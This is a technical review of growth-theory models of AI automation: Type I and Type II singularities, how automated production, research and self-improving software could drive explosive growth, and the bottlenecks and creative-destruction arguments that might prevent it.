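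The limit also depends on the assumption, carried over from the first simulation, that machines never get better at their tasks. If each machine did more every year, research effort could grow faster than the capital stock. Still, Growiec and colleagues interpret their estimates as evidence that the United States lacks the research capital needed to find ideas, and they prefer this explanation to the view that ideas are getting harder to find.

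The prospect of a shrinking population makes it more important whether automation can sustain the growth of ideas. Women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls steadily, the stock of ideas approaches a finite limit and living standards stagnate. If the number falls by 1 percent a year but automation makes each researcher 2 percent more effective each year, effective research labour still grows by 1 percent a year. But the number of workers is falling too, so the economy can build fewer machines, and the formula holds only if φ is at least one half. At 0.6, ideas would grow by 2.5 percent a year.

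It is also unclear why machines should take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Jones defends the assumption of exponential population growth by arguing that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. No comparable mechanism is known for automation. If each task is harder to automate than the last, the fraction may shrink, and growth may fade with it. If machines instead take over a constant number of tasks each year, they will eventually do all of them.

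*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with a feedback instead of the constant fraction. When technology improves by 1 percent, the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. With this feedback in the 2017 equation, φ at zero and an elasticity of one half, a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth if μ were one half, because each 1 percent improvement in technology would make them 1 percent more effective. Growth would fade if μ were lower, and if μ were higher it would speed up until machines ran short.

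## Theory: four routes to a singularity

In the models so far, people remained essential to some of the work in production or research. Aghion and colleagues next ask what happens if machines take over all of it. They give four examples in which growth explodes. The first assumes full automation of goods production, and the second assumes full automation of research. The third needs only partial automation, and the fourth starts from an AI that improves itself.

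### Two types of growth explosion

In a Type I singularity, growth rises without limit but output stays finite at any date, while in a Type II singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Which type occurs depends on how quickly each doubling of output follows the last.

In a Type II explosion, output passes every finite level within a limited time. For example, if an economy takes 25 years to double its output and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into 50 years. In a Type I explosion, growth also speeds up without limit, but output remains finite at every date. This happens if the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper bound.

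Many writers predict the year of a singularity, but Aghion and colleagues observe that some mean the year growth begins to accelerate and others the year it becomes infinite. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already worked on the mathematics of the second case in 1985. Seth Benzell called the classification the best he had seen in his review of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues. *Economic growth under transformative AI* adopted their labels for both cases and added two less dramatic possibilities. AI might cause a one-time, permanent increase in the growth rate, as the industrial revolution did, or it might even lower the rate.

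### Machines that produce all goods

The first example takes the chapter's model of goods production and sets the automated share to 100 percent. Labour drops out of the production function, which leaves

Y = A × K

Economists call this an AK model. The diminishing returns that stop investment from sustaining growth have gone. With a saving rate of s and a depreciation rate of δ, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. With technology improving at the rate g, output grows at

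g_Y = g + sA − δ

If the level of technology, A, starts at one third, capital is initially worth three years of output. With a saving rate of 21 percent, investment adds 7 percent a year to the capital stock at first, while depreciation removes 5 percent. Capital therefore grows by 2 percent, and if technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 3 percent. After 70 years A has doubled, investment adds 14 percent a year, and output grows by 10 percent. After 140 years growth is about 24 percent. The growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

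If technology stopped improving, growth would stay at 2 percent forever. Growth accelerates because machines make more machines while also getting better.

Aghion and colleagues assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Trammell points out in his review that a much weaker assumption is enough for the result. If a constant number of people still do all the research, growth in ideas slows down, but the stock of ideas still rises without limit, and so does the growth rate of output. In the table, technology initially grows at 1 percent in each case.

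| How technology improves | Output growth at the start | After 70 years | After 140 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% a year for ever | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| Fixed number of researchers, φ = 0 | 3% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Fixed number of researchers, φ = −2 | 3% | 5.5% | 7.3% |

φ measures the returns to existing knowledge, and a lower value means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Even at φ = −2, growth more than doubles in 140 years, although research itself is slowing down.

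Wages do not keep up with this growth. One machine can replace one worker at any task, so a worker earns what a machine earns, which is A. In the first row of the table, wages rise by 1 percent a year while output grows ever faster, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. With other assumptions about returns to scale, natural resources and the kind of technology people invent, wages may rise or fall, according to *Economic growth under transformative AI*.

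### Machines that do all research

In the second example, people produce all the goods, so Y = A × L, but machines do all the research. Writing dA/dt for the number of new ideas per year, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = K × A^φ

Aghion and colleagues begin with a shortcut. More ideas mean more output, more output means more research machines, and so K rises along with A. Replacing K by A, with a constant c for the units, gives

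dA/dt = c × A^(1+φ)

The exponent is now 1 + φ because A enters twice, once as existing knowledge and once in place of the machines. The growth rate of ideas is cA^φ. As ideas accumulate, this rate stays constant if φ is zero, falls if φ is negative, and rises if φ is positive.

To solve the equation for a positive φ, it helps to follow A^(−φ) instead of A. Its rate of change is −φA^(−φ−1) times dA/dt, which comes to −φc. This is a constant, so A^(−φ) falls in a straight line. It reaches zero at a finite date, and A is then infinite. If ideas grow at the rate g₀ at the start, the date is

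t* = 1 / (φ × g₀)

With initial growth of 2 percent, the singularity comes after 100 years if φ is 0.5 and after 50 years if φ is 1.

| Years from the start | Growth, φ = 0.5 | Stock of ideas, φ = 0.5 | Growth, φ = 1 | Stock of ideas, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.8 | 4% | 2 |
| 45 | 3.6% | 3.3 | 20% | 10 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | | |
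| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | | |

In both cases, the growth rate has only doubled halfway to the singularity. In year 50 of the slower case, growth is 4 percent a year, a rate several real economies have reached without AI.

The shortcut still needs justifying, because capital does not automatically keep pace with ideas. The economy has to build it out of output. In the full model, the growth rates of ideas and capital are

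g_A = (K/A) × A^φ and g_K = sL × (A/K) − δ

The proof in the chapter has three steps. Suppose first that ideas and capital grew at the same rate. The ratio A/K would then be constant, and so would g_K. But g_A would be rising, because A^φ rises, and the two rates could not stay equal. Aghion and colleagues conclude from this, after ruling out the opposite case, that ideas eventually grow faster than capital. Next they set δ to zero and sL to one and multiply the two growth rates. The ratios K/A and A/K cancel, which leaves

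g_A × g_K = A^φ

Since g_A is the larger of the two, its square must exceed A^φ, so g_A must exceed A^(φ/2). A^(φ/2) is the growth rate in the simplified equation with φ/2 in place of φ. In that equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date, so A must also do so here, where it grows faster.

The full model has a singularity under the same condition as the shortcut, but it arrives later because the economy has to produce the additional machines before they can do research. The shortcut leaves out that delay. When φ = 1, dividing dA/dt by dK/dt gives dA/dK = K, so A eventually grows in proportion to the square of K. The growth rate of ideas then rises with the square root of A, whereas in the shortcut it rises with A itself. If ideas and capital are on this path from the beginning and ideas grow by 2 percent a year at the start, the singularity is 100 years away instead of 50. For φ = 0.5,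 it is 200 years away instead of 100.

When a fixed number of people do the research, ideas explode only if φ exceeds one. Automating research lowers that threshold to zero, because the number of researchers can then grow with output. Romer's increasing returns then apply entirely to inputs that the economy can accumulate. Aghion and colleagues describe this as an even stronger acceleration than the first example, which is correct when it occurs. But it requires a positive φ, whereas the Type I explosion from automated goods production occurs at any value in the table above. *Economic growth under transformative AI* therefore treats automating production as the more robust route to faster growth, and describes automating research alone as unlikely to be enough.

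### Machines that do part of the work

Neither example tells us what happens when machines do only some of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, the remaining human tasks hold back growth, as in the previous two sections. With an elasticity of exactly one, partial automation can be enough. Aghion and colleagues show this with Cobb-Douglas production in both sectors:

Y = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

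dA/dt = K^β × S^λ × A^φ

Several of these letters have new meanings:

- σ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. It is not an elasticity of substitution.
- α is the weighted share of goods tasks that machines do.
- β is the weighted share of research tasks that machines do.
- λ measures how much additional researchers help.
- φ is still the returns to existing knowledge and has to be below one here.

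The number of workers L and the number of researchers S are constant, and people save a constant fraction of output. The economy has a Type II explosion if

σβ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

The chapter calls the left-hand side γ. If γ equals one, growth settles at a constant rate. If γ is less than one, growth fades unless the population is growing. The second example is a special case with σ = β = 1 and α = 0, where the condition reduces to φ > 0.

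A trial solution shows where the condition comes from. Guess that a singularity occurs at some date T and that ideas and capital grow as powers of the time remaining:

A ∝ (T − t)^(−p) and K ∝ (T − t)^(−q)

If p and q are positive, both become infinite at T. The rate of change of (T − t)^(−p) is proportional to (T − t)^(−p−1), so the two sides of the idea production function match only if p + 1 = βq + φp. Ignoring depreciation, the equation for capital requires q + 1 = σp + αq. Together they give

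p = (1 − α + β) / (σβ − (1 − α)(1 − φ))

q = (1 − φ + σ) / (σβ − (1 − α)(1 − φ))

The numerators are positive, so p and q are positive only if the denominator is, which is the condition above.

With α, β and φ at one half and σ at one, γ is 2. The numerators are 1 and 1.5 and the denominator is 0.25, so ideas grow like (T − t)^(−4) and capital like (T − t)^(−6). Output, which is proportional to A × K^(1/2), grows like (T − t)^(−7). Whenever the remaining time halves, ideas increase by a factor of 16, capital by 64 and output by 128.

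This explosion can still take a long time. On the path just described, output grows at the rate 7/(T − t), so if it grows by 3 percent today, the singularity is 233 years away. Growth reaches 4.3 percent after 70 years and 7.5 percent after 140. In the first example, which is only Type I, it reaches 10 and 24 percent over the same periods, so for several generations the type is a poor guide to how fast an economy grows.

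### The faulty proof and its replacements

A trial solution shows that one exploding path exists. To prove that every economy with γ above one explodes, Aghion and colleagues multiply the two growth rates, as before, and reduce the product to a power of A. In the last step they wrongly give the combined exponent as γ − 1, which is positive. The exponents in the line above actually add up to σ + α + β + φ − 3. In the worked example this sum is −1/2, whereas γ − 1 is 1. The inequality then implies only that the growth of ideas exceeds a quantity that shrinks as ideas accumulate, which can be true without an explosion.

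The October 2017 working paper by Aghion and colleagues contains the same step, so the error went unnoticed for some time before and after publication. The condition itself is correct, and Philip Trammell, who found the error, supplied a valid proof. Jones marks the mistake in the annotated copy on his website and credits Trammell.

The annotated copy also refers to a second proof, by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) explains that he was glad to find the proof was not trivial but had always suspected there was a cleaner one. He used the problem to test AI models, and in December 2025 he got an answer that he calls elegant and wishes he had thought of in 2017. His prompt included the set-up, the definition of γ and the condition for a singularity, γ > 1, so the model had to prove and explain the condition but did not have to discover it.

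The proof replaces A and K by a = A^(1−φ) and k = K^(1−α). This removes each variable from its own equation, apart from depreciation. In the worked example, a and k are the square roots of A and K, and with the constants set to one and no depreciation the equations become

da/dt = k/2 and dk/dt = a²/2

Capital and ideas each speed up the other's growth. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dk/da = a²/k, so k² eventually grows in proportion to a³. That makes da/dt proportional to a^(3/2). By the argument used for the second example, any exponent above one makes a infinite at a finite date. For other parameter values, the exponent exceeds one exactly when γ exceeds one.

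Depreciation doesn't change the condition, though the proof covers it only in a remark. The stock of ideas never falls in this model, so investment keeps capital above some positive minimum, and ideas keep accumulating. Eventually the feedback outweighs depreciation. Depreciation can delay the explosion, perhaps for a very long time.

Jones also reproduces the explanation of γ as the strength of a feedback loop. A 1 percent increase in ideas raises output and investment, which in the long run raises capital by σ/(1 − α) percent. A 1 percent increase in capital in turn raises the stock of ideas by β/(1 − φ) percent. In the worked example these figures are 2 and 1, so 1 percent more ideas leads to 2 percent more capital, then 2 percent more ideas, then 4 percent more capital, and so on. With σ at 0.4 instead of 1, each round would be 0.8 times as large as the last, and the effect would die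 out.

### From partial to full automation

If σ is one and machines do the same weighted share of tasks in both sectors, the condition holds when that share exceeds (1 − φ)/(2 − φ). This threshold is one third if φ is 0.5, one half if φ is zero and three quarters if φ is −2.

These thresholds depend on an elasticity of one. Aghion and colleagues consider a lower value more natural, so the thresholds should not be taken as milestones for a real economy.

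But as machines approach full automation of both goods and research, (1 − α)(1 − φ) goes to zero, so the condition holds whatever φ is. The elasticity does not matter either, because people no longer do any tasks in which machines could substitute for them. Trammell concludes that general AI (machines that can do everything in both sectors) always produces a Type II explosion in this model, however quickly ideas get harder to find. He thinks this could have been the chapter's main result, and regrets that Aghion and colleagues do not quite state it. In their published response, they said they agreed with all the reviewers' points.

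A low φ no longer prevents a singularity, because machines now produce machines and research effort can grow exponentially even before technology improves. If finding the next idea takes ten times as much effort as finding the last, the economy builds ten times as many machines. The singularity still arrives later when ideas get harder to find. With initial output growth of 3 percent and no depreciation, it is 100 years away if φ is zero and 167 years away if φ is −2.

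Trammell also notes that the chapter leaves out the case that seems to him to follow most directly from its model of research. In this case, technological progress itself drives the automation of research, and growth can explode for some parameter values. Suppose, as in the feedback described at the end of the previous section, that the share of research tasks only people can do shrinks by μ percent whenever technology improves by 1 percent. With an elasticity of one half and a fixed number of researchers, each 1 percent improvement then makes the researchers 2μ percent more effective. Ideas reach infinity at a finite date if φ is positive and φ + 2μ exceeds one. If φ is 0.5, a μ of just over one quarter is enough. People still do some essential research at every date before the singularity, so even with an elasticity below one, a singularity can occur without full automation beforehand if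 automation speeds up along with technology.

### Software that improves itself

In the examples so far, superintelligence is a by-product of automation. If technology makes machines better at all tasks, it also makes them better at cognitive ones. Futurists usually tell the story in the opposite order, with an AI that first improves itself and then transforms the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. A_cog is productivity at cognitive tasks, A_phys is productivity at physical tasks, and an AI works on its own improvement:

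dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1+ω)

This is the simplified equation from the second example with ω in place of φ. If ω is positive, a more capable AI improves itself at a faster percentage rate, and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. The equation doesn't include capital, so the AI can keep improving without anyone building more machines.

Infinite intelligence would also make output explode if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks in goods production is one or more. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, in which case the effect may be modest. Suppose people do all the work, half of the tasks are cognitive, and the elasticity is one half. If software could suddenly do unlimited amounts of the cognitive half at no cost, output would double, because only physical tasks would still limit it. Output would double again when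 the people who had done cognitive work moved to physical work, and would then stop rising at four times its original level.

The other route runs through research. A superintelligent AI might find ways to make physical work more productive, which the chapter represents as

dA_phys/dt = A_cog^ν × F(K, L)

If ν is positive, the growth rate of physical productivity becomes infinite at the same moment as intelligence. With K and L held constant, its level does so only if ν is at least as large as ω. Aghion and colleagues consider it clear that physical productivity explodes along with intelligence if ν is positive, but a positive ν guarantees this only for the growth rate. (The chapter writes γ for ν, although it has just used that letter for something else.)

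If ω = 1 and intelligence grows by 2 percent a year at first, it becomes infinite after 50 years. In this example, physical productivity initially grows by 1 percent a year.

| ν | Physical productivity one day before the singularity, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | About 9,000 |

One day before the singularity, intelligence is about 18,000 times its starting level. With ν at one half, physical productivity has only doubled by then, and it is still finite when intelligence becomes infinite. The equations cannot describe what happens afterwards. If intelligence instead levelled off at a very high value, physical productivity would keep growing fast, so the output boom would come after the intelligence explosion.

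Aghion and colleagues warn that both equations are particular choices and may well be wrong. The example is still useful because it separates two claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "singularity". Someone could consistently accept that software will improve itself explosively and deny that output will grow explosively.

### What a predicted infinity means

No real economy can produce infinite output, but Trammell argues that this is no reason to reject models with a singularity, because eternal exponential growth is presumably impossible too. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply its output by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Economists still use models of steady growth because such models can be accurate over decades or centuries. Similarly, a model with a singularity can describe an acceleration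 correctly until something it leaves out becomes important.

The model does not determine where that point is. In the simplified research example with φ = 1, ideas reach ten times their initial level five years before the singularity, a hundred times six months before and a thousand times about eighteen days before. Ceilings at a hundred times and a thousand times therefore imply nearly the same date for the end of the boom, although the level of technology reached differs tenfold. If the equations hold until then, they can help date the acceleration but provide almost no information about how far it goes.

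Critics who appeal to limits should therefore say where the limits are. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, argues that they seldom do. Many claim that physical laws or inputs in fixed supply would quickly stop the acceleration, without working out how much growth would accelerate before then.

One solution is to replace infinity with a finite threshold. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. The next table applies this threshold to the examples, all starting from 3 percent output growth. The Type II cases ignore depreciation and assume that ideas and capital are already on the exploding path. The dates illustrate the equations and are not forecasts.

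| Example | Type | Years until growth exceeds 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods tasks automated, technology improving by 1% a year | I | 158 | Never |
| All research tasks automated, φ = 1 | II | 60 | 67 |
| Half of both automated, φ = 0.5, elasticity of one | II | 210 | 233 |
| All of both automated, φ = 0 | II | 90 | 100 |
| All of both automated, φ = −2 | II | 150 | 167 |

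The Type I economy passes the threshold 50 years before one of the Type II economies. Over horizons shorter than two centuries, the parameters and the starting point matter more than whether the curve eventually becomes vertical.

The 2017 models have a single final good, so it is clear what it means for output to double or become infinite. A real economy produces many goods whose prices change, and statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each good by its share of spending. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) examines how poorly this measure can track technology. As Anson Ho summarises the argument, technological development could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude while real GDP growth hardly changed. A good that becomes almost free may lose almost all its weight in the statistics, so measured growth might not explode even if machines'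 capabilities did.

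## Theory: what could prevent an explosion

Aghion and colleagues follow their examples of growth explosions with four objections. People may remain essential to some tasks, ideas may become too hard to find, and some essential processes may barely improve however clever the machines are. If innovations follow one another very quickly, there may also be no profit in making the next one. In his review, Trammell complained that Aghion and colleagues gave such obstacles the "last word". The objections differ in strength, and some rule out infinite output but still allow growth far above anything on record.

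### Tasks that only people can do

In 2017 it was an open question whether AI could ever perform every essential cognitive task, and Aghion and colleagues did not take a side. If it can't, people remain a bottleneck whenever the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

How much this matters depends on how many tasks are left to people. If they keep 1 percent of the tasks forever and the elasticity is one half, output can't explode, because it can't exceed 10,000 times what they could produce without machines. With one unit of labour and 9,801 units of capital, the economy would produce half that maximum, or 5,000 times what the labour could produce alone. Its capital would be worth about two years of output, less than in most of the earlier examples.

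In that economy, people do 1 percent of the work and earn half of the national income. Whoever automated the last tasks could capture part of that income, so the incentive to remove a bottleneck grows as it becomes more costly. But some tasks cannot be automated however strong the incentive or good the machines, for example if the law requires a human judge.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks one can certainly make the case that this time is different, because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had. He asks what would happen if AI could do every cognitive task, and AI with advanced robots every physical task, more cheaply than people. The history of automation doesn't show that AI will manage this, but it can't rule it out either, because no earlier machine was a candidate for all the remaining work.

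### Running out of ideas

Even if machines do all the research, each new idea may take more effort than the last. Automating research alone makes growth explode only if φ, the returns to existing knowledge, is positive, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that many models and much of the evidence point to low values.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. The first is the "burden of knowledge", which Benjamin Jones, one of the paper's three authors, described in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it, and they have limited time and brainpower. An AI that could absorb far more of what is known might escape this burden. The second, which Samuel Kortum modelled in 1997, is that researchers find the easy ideas first, as if they were fishing out a pond. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might solve the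 problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". A shortage of ideas left to find would also hold back an AI that was trying to improve itself. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* repeats the image to explain why even a superintelligence might run out of ideas.

Economists estimate φ from the work of human researchers, so their estimates combine both effects. At φ = −2, research effort has to rise by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas to keep growth constant. Suppose x of those 3 percentage points come from the burden of knowledge, and AI removes them. The value of φ that applies to AI is then x − 2. For the automation of research alone to cause an explosion, the burden of knowledge would have to account for more than two thirds of the increase in effort, and economists cannot tell from an estimate of the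 total whether it does.

The objection is much weaker if machines also produce all the goods, since output then explodes at any value of φ. Preventing this requires a maximum level of technology that no amount of effort can exceed. Later slides by Aghion and colleagues include this possibility.

But growth could still be fast even if the supply of ideas is finite. In the earlier example of an economy in which machines produce all the goods, output would grow by 2 percent a year if technology never improved. If ideas ran out after technology had doubled, output would grow by 9 percent a year from then on. If they ran out after technology had improved tenfold, output would grow by 65 percent a year, until the economy ran short of something it couldn't manufacture.

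*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on growth theory, discusses evidence that improving individual products takes more and more research. This evidence is compatible with entrepreneurs abandoning a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replacing it with a new one with more room for improvement. Aghion and colleagues similarly conjecture that if AI took over the copying of existing technology, people could concentrate on inventing new kinds of products, and ideas might even become easier to find. However, this only helps if new kinds of products do not themselves get harder to find.

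### Essential processes that barely improve

The third objection applies even if machines can do everything and a superintelligence already exists. So far, technology has improved all tasks equally. Aghion and colleagues now give each task its own productivity:

Y = [∫(aᵢXᵢ)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Xᵢ is the input into task i, which may be machines or people, and aᵢ is its productivity. Take ρ = −1, an elasticity of one half, and divide one unit of input evenly among all the tasks. If half of the tasks have productivity a and the other half b, output is

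Y = 1 / (½/a + ½/b)

With a and b both equal to one, output is one. If a becomes infinite, the first term disappears and output doubles. It doubles again, to four, once the inputs move to the other half of the tasks, as in the earlier example of unlimited cognitive work. It then stays at four unless b improves or the economy gets more inputs. The table also shows the gains from finite improvements.

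| Productivity in the improving half | Output if inputs stay put | Output if inputs move to where they help most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.3 |
| Infinite | 2 | 4 |

Aghion and colleagues use computing as their example of rapid improvement. They find that computing speed rose by a factor of more than 10¹¹ between Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of 1943, and the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight of 2016, or about 43 percent a year for 73 years. If half of all tasks improved this much, the economy in the table would be within a thousandth of 1 percent of its ceiling, so even faster computers would add practically nothing. For this reason, they suggest that Moore's law, the steady shrinking and cheapening of transistors, may be a cautionary tale. Economic growth did not accelerate, and may have slowed, while computers became vastly faster.

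Their example of an essential process that improves slowly is power generation. Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat from burning fuel an engine can turn into work. If the steam is at 600°C and the surroundings are at 25°C, the maximum is 66 percent, so even a superintelligence could get at most 1.65 times as much electricity from the same fuel as a plant that now achieves 40 percent.

Neither example rules out very large gains. Carnot's theorem limits the electricity from each tonne of fuel, but not the number of power plants. The history of computing is an example of machines getting faster at tasks they already did. If greater speed also lets AI take over tasks that people did before, the automated share of tasks rises, which did not happen with faster arithmetic alone.

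The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity, ε. When productivity becomes infinite in a share θ of tasks and inputs can move freely, output rises by a factor of (1 − θ)^(−1/(1−ε)).

| Elasticity | Increase in output, half of tasks infinitely productive | Increase in output, 90% of tasks infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
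| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

An elasticity below one is enough to rule out infinite output in this example, but the gains will be modest only if the elasticity is low and a large share of tasks are hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links keep the acceleration slow even after machines have taken over most tasks, though this result depends on their calibration.

These ceilings also assume a fixed amount of input. If machines do all the tasks, the economy can build more of them, and Aghion and colleagues concede that growth may then continue and even accelerate if the difficult tasks improve somewhat. If technology could improve only fourfold, output could quadruple just once with fixed inputs. In the automated economy described above, the same improvement would raise output growth from 2 to 23 percent a year, enough to double output about every three years.

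Land, energy and raw materials could end this growth if production depends on them heavily enough, since investment can't increase them without limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that explosive growth requires returns to scale of about 0.68 on the inputs that an economy can accumulate, so doubling those inputs has to raise output by at least 60 percent. The returns to labour and capital together currently appear to be well above this threshold. According to the review, this is reasonably good evidence that full automation would bring some acceleration, but the acceleration could be short and end before growth reached 30 percent a year.

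### New methods for old tasks

Elasticities estimated from past data describe the methods people used at the time, and a task that is essential to one method may not be essential to the purpose it serves. In 1950, sending a document required one person to type it and another to carry it. Faster typing could not make up for slow delivery, so an economist would have found an elasticity between the two tasks close to zero. Email later made it unnecessary to carry most documents.

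A new method can overtake an old one even if it is inefficient at first. Suppose the old method is the one in the example, with a ceiling of four, and a new method avoids the half of the tasks that can't improve but initially produces only a hundredth as much from the same inputs. Nobody would use it then, so it would not show up in the data. But if its output rises in proportion to productivity in the improving tasks, it passes the old method's ceiling once that productivity has risen 400-fold. If that productivity doubled about every two years, as computing speed did, this would take less than twenty years.

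This weakens the case for extrapolating past elasticities, but some bottlenecks remain. Email needs electricity, and solar panels have their own physical limits, even though Carnot's limit for steam engines does not constrain them in the same way. Past data also include many changes of method. The estimates by Growiec and colleagues are below one even though they cover half a century in which laboratories replaced much of their equipment. Such estimates are probably a better guide to an AI that speeds up existing procedures than to one that invents new ones.

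### Creative destruction

An appendix to the 2017 chapter applies Aghion and Peter Howitt's approach to growth to AI and concludes that a superintelligence could end growth. Their approach is based on Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which economies grow as innovations displace older technologies. Aghion and Howitt turned this idea into a mathematical model at MIT in 1987, as they recall in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, and the theory earned them a share of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics (Temple University lecture, 2025).

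In the basic model, a fixed number of people choose between manufacturing and research. If n of them do research, innovations arrive at an average rate of λn a year. Each innovation multiplies productivity by γ and gives its inventor a monopoly until the next one replaces it. (Both λ and γ have new meanings here.) With yearly profits of π, measured relative to productivity, and an interest rate of r, the monopoly is worth

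v = π / (r + λn)

If the interest rate is 5 percent and innovations arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year, the monopoly is worth 6.7 years of profits, compared with 20 years if nobody ever replaced it. Economists call this loss business stealing, because part of the new inventor's gain is profit that the old inventor loses. People move into research until its expected reward, λγv, equals the manufacturing wage.

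The appendix divides each innovation into two stages. First a new general-purpose technology arrives, at a rate of μ a year. Then human researchers have to invent a product that puts it to use. Once they have done so, everyone works in manufacturing until the next general-purpose technology arrives. AI enters the model only by raising μ. An average cycle lasts 1/μ + 1/(λn) years, so growth is

g = ln γ × μλn / (μ + λn)

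Aghion and colleagues let μ become infinite, so that the first stage takes no time, and conclude that research "obviously" falls to zero. The human stage would then take forever, and growth would stop. They explain that human research brings no private return when innovations follow one another without delay.

They add two qualifications. The first is that growth could explode as before if machines could also do the second stage, so this objection, like the first objection, depends on an essential human task. The second is that somebody may have to pay for a faster first stage. As human research disappeared, there would be less and less reason to pay, so μ would not become infinite and AI would not end growth. They respond to this point in a footnote, where they suggest that a superintelligence might make the first stage ever cheaper.

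### Does the limit follow?

The printed equations do not appear to support the claim that research falls to zero. In the two-stage model, a new innovation is worth

v₂ = [π₂ + μπ₁/(r + λn)] / (r + μ)

where π₂ is the profit while everyone waits for the next general-purpose technology, and π₁ is the profit while researchers are working on a product to replace the current one. As μ becomes very large, π₂ and r hardly matter any more, and v₂ approaches π₁/(r + λn). This is the same formula as in the basic model, in which people do research and the economy grows.

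The economic reason is that the second stage still takes time. However quickly general-purpose technologies arrive, nobody can displace the current monopolist until human researchers develop the next product. If all researchers stopped working, the monopoly would last forever and would be very valuable, so some people would return to research.

In a numerical example of the effect's size, each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, λ is 0.6, the labour force is one, and the intermediate good has an exponent of 0.8 in the production function.

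| Average wait for a general-purpose technology | Share of people in research during the second stage | Average length of the second stage | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 72% | 2.3 years | 1.48% |
| 5 years | 36% | 4.6 years | 1.90% |
| 2 years | 22% | 7.4 years | 1.93% |
| 1 year | 19% | 8.7 years | 1.89% |
| 0.1 years | 17% | 9.9 years | 1.83% |
| None | 17% | 10 years | 1.82% |

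A faster first stage discourages research, as Aghion and colleagues argue. Past a certain point it also lowers growth slightly, but growth settles at 1.82 percent instead of falling to zero. If nobody did research in the last row, a worker who switched to research could expect to earn 3.6 times the manufacturing wage.

This is a check of the algebra, not a published correction. Jones's January 2026 note deals with the faulty proof of the third example, and his annotated copy of the chapter marks no error in the appendix. His later slides on the chapter list only the three technological objections, though they mention that there are others.

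### Imitation and business stealing

The appendix's conclusion would be easier to defend if AI helped rivals copy inventions. Suppose rivals succeed at an average rate of m a year, and the inventor's profits then disappear. The value of an innovation becomes π/(r + m + λn), which goes to zero as copying becomes instant. With the interest rate at 5 percent and λn at 10 percent, an innovation that rivals copy after a year on average is worth less than one year of profits, compared with 6.7 years of profits without copying.

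Aghion and colleagues discuss imitation elsewhere in the chapter, without a formal model, and expect that it could either encourage or discourage innovation. Where firms face little competition, some threat of imitation may push them to innovate to stay ahead. If copying is too quick, they will expect to lose the benefits and stop innovating. Inventors might also rely on trade secrets instead of patents, since a patent discloses the invention to everyone's machines. Firms in rich countries could automate imitation and devote all their research to new products, while poorer countries that could not afford the machines would have to use their own researchers to catch up. Aghion and colleagues expect incomes around the world to diverge as a result.

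Benzell, reviewing the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, found its discussion of firms disappointing because it lacked a model. The chapter cites one attempt to measure the opposing effects, a 2016 study of information technology by Salome Baslandze. The technology gave firms better access to each other's knowledge, which helped them innovate but also made it easier to take business from one another. Baslandze found that business stealing had been large in the United States and that productivity growth would have accelerated much more without it. In her study, business stealing reduced the gains from a new technology but did not end growth. Aghion and colleagues suggest repeating her exercise for AI.

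Trammell adds that attempts to steal ideas could run into bottlenecks too. An AI might work out how to make a rival's drug within minutes, but the firm would still have to build a factory and get the drug approved.

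## Documents: how the discussant and other participants responded

Most results in the 2017 chapter depend on whether people keep some essential tasks. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Francois (2019) thought they eventually would not, because he found the scientists at the conference compelling on this point. He left the analysis of singularities to Aghion and his co-authors and asked the political questions of who would own machines that did everything better than people and who would decide what the machines were for.

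According to Francois, many discussions at the conference centred on whether machines would one day outperform people at everything. The scientists disagreed about when this would happen, but few doubted that it would. He accepted that it might take many generations and asked readers to imagine that it had already happened.

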